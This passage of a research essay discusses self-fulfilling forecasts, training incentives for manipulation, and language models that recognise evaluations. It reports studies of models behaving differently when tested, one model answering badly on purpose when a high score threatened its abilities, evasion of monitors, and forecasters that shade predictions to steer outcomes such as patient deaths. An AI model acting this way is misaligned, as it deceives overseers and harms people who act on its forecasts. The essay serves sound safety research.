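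2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p),

where R′(p) is the slope of R, which measures how strongly the event responds to a small change in the report. At a fixed point, p equals R(p), so the first part is zero. The second part is zero only if the slope is zero or the report is exactly 0.5. At any other fixed point between 0 and 1, a slightly false report costs almost nothing in accuracy and makes the outcome more predictable. This is why Oesterheld and colleagues find that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

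In their bank-run example, the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09, but a predictor that can report any probability does best by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then about 0.95, and the expected loss falls to 0.054. The best low forecast, about 0.03, has an expected loss of 0.078. A predictor that minimised its expected Brier loss would therefore probably cause a run on the bank.

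The same expression shows how false the best report can be. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − 0.5),

so the error equals the slope multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5. If each rise of ten percentage points in the report makes the event two points more likely, the slope is 0.2 and the error is at most ten points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for any number of outcomes. In their simulations with two outcomes and straight-line responses, the largest errors reached the bound whenever the slope was 0.5 or less. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, because the outcome then follows almost any report.

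They also generated random linear responses for predictions with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring report in 948 cases. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. In most cases, this distance was far below the general bound. The report's average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. These numbers come from randomly generated responses, so they don't indicate how far a real forecaster's reports would be from the truth.

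A different scoring rule can make the error as small as the evaluator likes, but only if there are two outcomes and the evaluator knows a limit on the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, such rules make the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. None of these bounds applies to the intensive care unit, where a tiny change in the report around 70% changes the risk of death by 70 percentage points.

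### What gradient training rewards

The calculation assumes a predictor that looks for the best-scoring report, but ordinary training may not produce one. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network slightly after each example in the direction that would have reduced the loss for the outcome that occurred. If the outcome is y, the Brier loss (p − y)² changes with the report p at the rate 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − R(p)). This is the first part of the rate above. The part that rewards influence, R′(p)(1 − 2p), is missing because the algorithm treats the outcome as fixed.

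Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain that this is true even if people read the predictions during training. Under suitable conditions, training then leads to a fixed point rather than the best-scoring report. Suppose the newspaper's AI repeatedly moves its forecast towards the probability of a run that the previous forecast produced. A forecast that starts at 0.59 falls to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.61 rises to 0.9. The AI has no preference for either, but the bank's survival depends on where training started.

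The intensive care unit example has no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that gradient descent would keep the report fluctuating around 70%. When the report is above the threshold, most patients survive and training lowers it. When it is below, most patients die and training raises it. This can continue only if the average death rate matches the average report, so about 70% of patients would die, even though the training never rewarded influence.

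A predictor cannot influence past events, so no method of training on historical data can reward it for doing so. Hudson and Treutlein add that such training may favour an honest predictor because it follows a simpler rule. An honest predictor estimates the probability of each outcome and reports it. A predictor that maximises its expected score has to make the same estimates and then calculate which report would score best. On past events the honest estimate always has the best expected score, so the extra calculation gains nothing. The two rules can lead to different reports when people act on the predictions. If an event would have an 80% chance of happening after a report of 80%, and a 30% chance after a report of 30%, the score-maximiser prefers to report 80%, because its expected Brier loss is 0.16 rather than 0.21, while the honest predictor has no preference.

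*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the optimistic case into a design for an AI system. The paper calls training consequence-invariant if it depends only on a fixed data set and prior assumptions, and never on what happened after somebody used a prediction. The design also records most statements in the training text as claims by a particular source. If a person writes that they want power, the predictor should treat this as evidence about the person and not as a goal to imitate.

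Bengio and colleagues prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are. They argue that a predictor could cause the kind of disaster they consider only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors would do this, and nothing in the training favours them.

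How rare coordinated false answers are depends partly on how a network produces its answers. If each false answer needed its own separate error, a coordinated set would be very unlikely. But one general rule, such as reporting whatever will score best, could distort every answer that people read. The simplicity argument suggests, but does not prove, that training would not produce such a rule.

The design includes a guardrail that blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk of giving no answer. Even a perfectly accurate guardrail would let predictor B's report of 70% through, because that report leads to the same death rate as no report. Bengio and colleagues also exclude harm from honest mistakes and from deliberate misuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which discusses the same type of system, acknowledges that an AI trying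 only to predict correctly may still in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

### How manipulation could still arise

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to. The predictor might search possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, either because developers built it to or because it learned to. It might also generalise, so that a rule learned from historical data produces new behaviour when predictions affect outcomes.

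A predictor trained only on past events could become manipulative if it searches for the best-scoring report and understands how its reports affect outcomes. Its training never rewarded manipulation but always rewarded that search. For past patients, the search finds 90%, the honest answer. For a new patient, the same search finds 70% once the predictor understands the intensive care unit's threshold.

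The remaining two involve other ways of producing a predictor. Developers might stop relying on gradient descent to build powerful models, or some other selection process might favour influential predictors. Competition between companies could be such a process. If hospitals try both A and B and renew the contract for whichever has the lower loss in use, B will spread even though no training algorithm rewarded its influence.

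Some reinforcement learning methods, unlike ordinary gradient descent on outcomes, try various reports and make the ones that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for the good score. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such methods reward influence if the reports affect outcomes during training. Training on past events would avoid this problem, but a company that used such a method to update its forecaster on questions from paying clients could teach it to manipulate those clients.

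### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods respond to a reward for influence. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could improve its performance through some behaviour but acts as if it could not. They worried that developers might reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method, even if the measure of performance stayed the same.

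In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If that other number normally has a variance of 1, the learner can accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to avoid an average squared error of 1 later. Learners trained by gradient descent almost never did this.

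Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. The learners still used gradient descent between replacements, but in large populations they often gave the false prediction. A learner that happened to make its later predictions easier had lower losses, so the selection process copied it.

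A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an extreme version of this process. In it, a training algorithm scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails a task and leaves them alone when it succeeds. After a very long time, the resulting model will be one that succeeds at every later task, including by influencing which tasks it faces. The commenter first thought this might apply to common training methods, but later accepted that it doesn't apply to gradient descent, though it may to evolutionary algorithms.

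Krueger and colleagues' second test shows that a learner can exploit its influence without any selection among copies. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the algorithm, Q-learning, to maximize only the current round's score, so the agent should have defected. In three of five runs, agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. When an agent that seldom changes its move cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the algorithm credited the current move with points that the previous move had earned.

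They also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what readers were interested in and how likely they were to return. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a stronger version of a system can fail a test for this behaviour that a weaker version passed.

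One remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefited from its influence. This reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in the two simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

These experiments support the claim that gradient descent on prediction errors does not reward influence, and they show that a developer can easily lose that protection. But in all of them the learner's behaviour affected the data it was still learning from. A predictor trained only on historical data has no such effect during training, so the experiments provide little evidence about what it would do when people begin to read its predictions.

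### Models that behave alike in every training episode

If two predictors give the same answers throughout training, a developer would have to examine their internal workings to find out which one training had produced. This conclusion comes from the discussion of Wei Dai's post, where Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the oracle's score. One reply compares a model that minimises the actual distance between its answer and the correct label with a model that minimises the number the machine computes. The two behave identically in every training episode in which the machine works normally, but the second would tamper with the machine if given the opportunity.

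The commenter then noticed that the model that optimises for the actual distance is not safe either, because it could reduce the distance by changing the label. In the intensive care unit, the label is whether the patient dies. Developers want a model that minimises the distance while acting as though it could not affect the label. The commenter called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

That seems to contradict the argument that honest prediction is the simpler rule. The two arguments make different assumptions about what a network learns, and historical data are consistent with both. If the network learns to pursue a goal, such as being close to the label, training has to add a special exception to make it ignore one way of achieving that goal. If it learns to estimate probabilities and report them, exploiting its influence on outcomes is the extra behavior that training would have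 to add.

Hudson and Treutlein do not find the simplicity argument conclusive. They conclude that a predictor that ignores every effect of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to train one reliably. Even an honest predictor might consider how people will react to a forecast and report one that comes true because of their reaction.

They give one reason to expect such forecasts to be fairly benign. If a forecast shows people that an action will end badly for them, they will usually not take it, and the forecast will not come true. So the forecasts that come true will tend to look good to their readers. Bank runs are an exception, because each customer is better off withdrawing early if a run is coming, even though all would be better off if nobody did.

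### Evidence from toy settings

The experiments on these incentives all used toy settings. Krueger and colleagues built environments in which influence was easy to discover and was rewarded. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports for invented response functions, without training a predictor. In Hudson's experiments with eight actions, the training algorithm traced each prediction's effect on the decision, which ordinary training does not do.

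Hudson found that removing the reward for influence undid learned manipulation less well than competition between two slightly different forecasts did. Hudson likens removing this reward to training on historical data alone, so historical training may be a weak remedy for a predictor that has already learned to manipulate, even if it would not teach a new one to do so.

None of these experiments involved a language model. The model trained on Polymarket questions was one, but its developers tested it on other resolved questions, so its improved scores don't show whether it would behave like A or B. Researchers could test this by describing the intensive care unit to such a model, including the 70% threshold, and asking for a prediction that doctors will read. A report of 70% would be a warning sign, while 90% would be weaker evidence because a capable model might realise that the doctors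 were fictional.

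## Language models that recognise a test

Predictor B in the intensive care example did well on past patients because the admission date showed that no doctor would read its report. Language models often have more clues than that. A test question may have an old date, concern a subject far removed from anyone who could act on the answer, or be formatted like a benchmark. If a model answers well when such clues are present and differently when they are absent, its test score measures only how well it answers with the clues.

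Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour, so recognition, mention and changed behaviour each need separate evidence.

### A model that is right 80% of the time

Suppose a model classifies cases as tests or live cases, and correctly classifies 80% of each. It answers honestly when it classifies a case as a test and slants its answer when it classifies the case as live. It will then slant its answers in 80% of live cases and in the 20% of tests it misclassifies. An evaluator who sees only the tests will measure a quarter of the rate at which the model slants its answers in live cases.

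If the model is right about whether it is being tested with probability a, the evaluator finds (1 − a)/a of the true rate. At 95% accuracy, the evaluator finds about a twentieth of it. Selecting tests at random after the model has answered holds its accuracy to 50%, at which the measured and true rates are equal.

Suppose predictor B in the intensive care unit classifies cases as live, meaning that a doctor will read the prediction, or withheld, with 80% accuracy. It reports a 70% risk for cases it classifies as live and 90% for the rest. Its expected Brier loss on withheld predictions is 0.098, compared with 0.09 for an honest predictor, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 predictions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the evaluator noticed the lowered reports and assumed they were as common in live cases as in withheld ones, the evaluator would expect 34 deaths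 per 100 patients, but there would be 76.

Whether an evaluator notices shading depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes as well as their number. A model that recognises every test but mistakes 40% of live cases for tests also has 80% accuracy when tests and live cases are equally common. It shades its predictions in 60% of live cases and in no tests, so the evaluator finds no shading. A model that recognises every live case but only 60% of tests has the same accuracy, but it shades its predictions in all live cases and 40% of tests, which is much easier to notice.

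### Telling tests from real use

Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model the transcript of a conversation and asking whether it came from an evaluation. Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark of this kind in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine leading models reached an AUC of 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. Here the AUC measures how well a model separates test transcripts from real ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

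*EvalDetectBench* updates the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output for a real task. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

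An AUC can be converted into an accuracy if a model's ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves with the same spread. The last column of the table is also based on the assumption that the model biases its answer whenever it classifies a case as real.

| Measurement | AUC | Equivalent accuracy | Share of the true rate of shading that a test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 12 models | 0.76 | 69% | 45% |
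| Best model in 2025, all transcripts | 0.83 | 75% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 81% | 24% |
| Best model in 2025, agent transcripts | 0.95 | 88% | 14% |

The 80% in the example is therefore close to what a leading model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But the result depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has verified, and on transcripts from public sources that may not resemble a company's real traffic.

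All the models also rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. A model that seems to recognise tests could therefore be partly recognising another model's style.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models instead of questioning them. They looked for a pattern that differed between prompts mentioning a real user and prompts mentioning an AI evaluator, then measured how well it separated ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer gave an AUC above 0.7. Some other layers did worse than chance, so the result depends on which layer is used.

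### Voiced awareness

The same six models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model on the honesty benchmark, and another AI graded them for signs of test awareness, finding none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The strength of the internal pattern was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer. But artificially strengthening the pattern made some models mention tests more often, so the two are at least partly connected.

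Voiced awareness can increase without any training on safety tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described an experimental training run from the development of the model o3, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) gives more detail. The run trained the model to solve problems, before any safety training. The share of samples in which the model voiced awareness that its conduct was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on conduct tests and stayed at zero on ability tests. Broader reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the answer became more common on both.

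The highest recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model. It concluded that, partly because of this awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

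More realistic tests seem to reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra writing the next turn and another AI simulating the tools. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but different models produced that traffic, so the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI puts more weight on a comparison in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Sol was right 57.4% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.574. At that AUC, a test's measured rate of shading would be about four-fifths of the true rate. Astra might be better than Sol at telling real and simulated continuations apart.

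A low rate of voiced awareness does not show that a model is unaware of being tested. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model did better than its predecessor on voiced awareness but could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and not always voiced. Anthropic found that voiced awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Astra's written reasoning may be an even less reliable guide, since OpenAI found that the model can sometimes avoid detection by monitors when instructed to.

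### Behaving differently because of the test

The simplest way to see whether awareness changes behaviour is to tell a model that it is in a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages. They put a short note before each request and varied only that note. When the note announced a formal safety evaluation, the models refused 13.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests, and 3.9 points more of the harmless ones, than without an announcement.

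A narrower comparison suggests that the models reacted to more than the test, possibly to the mention of safety. According to some notes, the company logged responses to improve its service, and according to others, a safety team reviewed the logs. The second kind raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than the first, although it didn't include the word "test" or "evaluation".

Garg and colleagues told the models about the test, so these results do not show how often a model would notice one and react. If Δ is the change in behaviour when a model takes a case for a test, and the model classifies both kinds of case with accuracy a, the difference between tested and live cases is

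(2a − 1)Δ.

With 80% accuracy and a Δ of 13.8 points, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests would be about 8.3 points higher in tests than in live use. This assumes that a model reacts equally strongly whether it infers a test or reads about one. If a model recognises tests perfectly but never changes its behaviour in response, both Δ and the behaviour gap are zero.

Other experiments show that Δ can be small or have an unexpected sign. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that somebody would grade the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. A cautious answer therefore doesn't show that a model has taken the request for a test.

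Calling the situation hypothetical made some models less careful. One small model's compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 percentage points. A model that recognises a test as artificial could therefore behave worse in it than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when Astra attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this had influenced Astra's actions.

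OpenAI's study of o3 found that remarks about being in a test affected how often the finished model misbehaved. During the training run, however, reasoning about grading and oversight increased greatly while misbehaviour stayed common, so the model could reason at length about what the graders wanted and still act against it. In a test of whether the model would falsify survey answers, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended close to where it began.

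Awareness also does not explain all of Astra's apparent improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had voiced awareness. This is evidence against voiced awareness as the cause, though unvoiced awareness could still have contributed.

Developers have sometimes discounted their own tests for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios involving crimes such as blackmail. The model's output had often included statements that it was being evaluated, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation.

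### Format without intent

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the models know, in any interesting sense, that they are being tested. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions or stock phrases, and a model may only have learned to associate such text with certain answers.

Nayan and colleagues found good evidence for this view. They asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts, and 24 did better than chance, with a top AUC of 0.714. They then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The top AUC fell to 0.622. One version of Llama fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it was classifying by format. It classified nearly every prompt that looked like a benchmark question as a test, including the real requests.

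Some models still did better than chance on these prompts, so format does not explain everything. In further experiments, models' internal activity still differed between tests and real use after rewriting had made their answers worse than chance. But only one of 15 correlations between the different measures of awareness was significant, so a model's score on one measure is a poor predictor of its scores on the others.

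The sceptical reading weakens the case that models are trying to deceive evaluators, but it offers much less reassurance about test scores. Predictor B could use the date of admission without any idea of what an evaluator is, and its test score would be just as misleading. The reading does affect the remedy. If a model reacts to format, an evaluator can remove much of the behaviour gap by giving test questions the same format as live ones, whereas a model that understands its situation might find other clues.

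### Past events and questions that readers can influence

These experiments did not test the two distinctions that matter most for forecasting. One is between resolved and future events, and the other is between outcomes that an answer could influence and outcomes that it could not.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on the first. Nine models were given resolved Metaculus questions and told to use only what people knew before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, and about 276 had resolved after all of them. If the models could ignore later information, they should have done about equally well on both groups, provided the questions were equally hard. They did better on the questions that resolved before the cutoffs, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference that existed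 without it.

Difficulty alone did not explain the result. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier loss of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data did not cover that period as DeepSeek's did. On events that neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of explanations mentioned nothing after the pretend date. Yet when the models wrote out their reasoning, the remaining difference in loss between the two groups of questions was 0.097 for these models and 0.067 for the others. The results reflect leaked outcomes, which a model can use without recognising a test. But a remembered outcome is also strong evidence that an event is past, and a model that reacted to this evidence could behave differently on every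 question where it remembered the answer.

Dates are a less reliable clue, because official training cutoffs are inexact. The product around a model can also give it information about events after its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A model tested without those instructions may have a different idea of the current date than it has when people use the app.

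A model may not need to detect a test to answer differently on one, because a question's subject can reveal whether the reader could influence the outcome. When a finance ministry asks whether a bank will fail, the model can tell that the reader could rescue the bank. If a model shaded its answers only for readers with this kind of power, a benchmark limited to earthquakes and foreign elections would not reveal the shading, however many questions it included. Matching the format of real questions would not help, because the subjects would still show that the reader has no such power.

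### From refusals to forecasts

Apart from *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, these studies measured recognition or conduct, such as refusing a dangerous request or falsifying a record. None measured whether a model that recognises a test gives more accurate probabilities on it. A 13.8-point change in refusal rate therefore does not show how much a forecast would change.

The effect on forecasts may be smaller, for two reasons. Safety training teaches models to refuse some requests, and a mention of safety may trigger what they learned, but a question about oil prices has no obvious equivalent. Also, in the o3 training run, awareness of conduct tests never appeared on tests of ability, and forecasting questions are more like tests of ability than tests of conduct.

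One of OpenAI's conduct tests is closer to forecasting, because it consists of questions with right answers. The model reads that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the loss of some of its abilities. The finished o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in the experimental run. The model had a reason to answer badly during the test, so its score would understate its ability in use. For a forecaster with an incentive to influence outcomes, the score would instead overstate accuracy in use, because the forecaster could gain from distorting its answers only when people read them. The o3 result weakens the assumption that a model's accuracy is unaffected by the consequences it expects from its answers, but researchers designed the scenario to elicit misbehaviour.

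Researchers could measure the effect on forecasts with a method like Garg and colleagues'. They could give a model many unresolved questions and tell it, at random, either that a client will read the answer before making a decision or that nobody will read it until the outcome is known. They could then calculate the average difference between the stated probabilities without waiting for any outcomes.

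The researchers would have to ask for the same quantity in both conditions, such as the chance of the event if the client does nothing. Otherwise even honest forecasts could differ, because a client who reads a warning may prevent the event.
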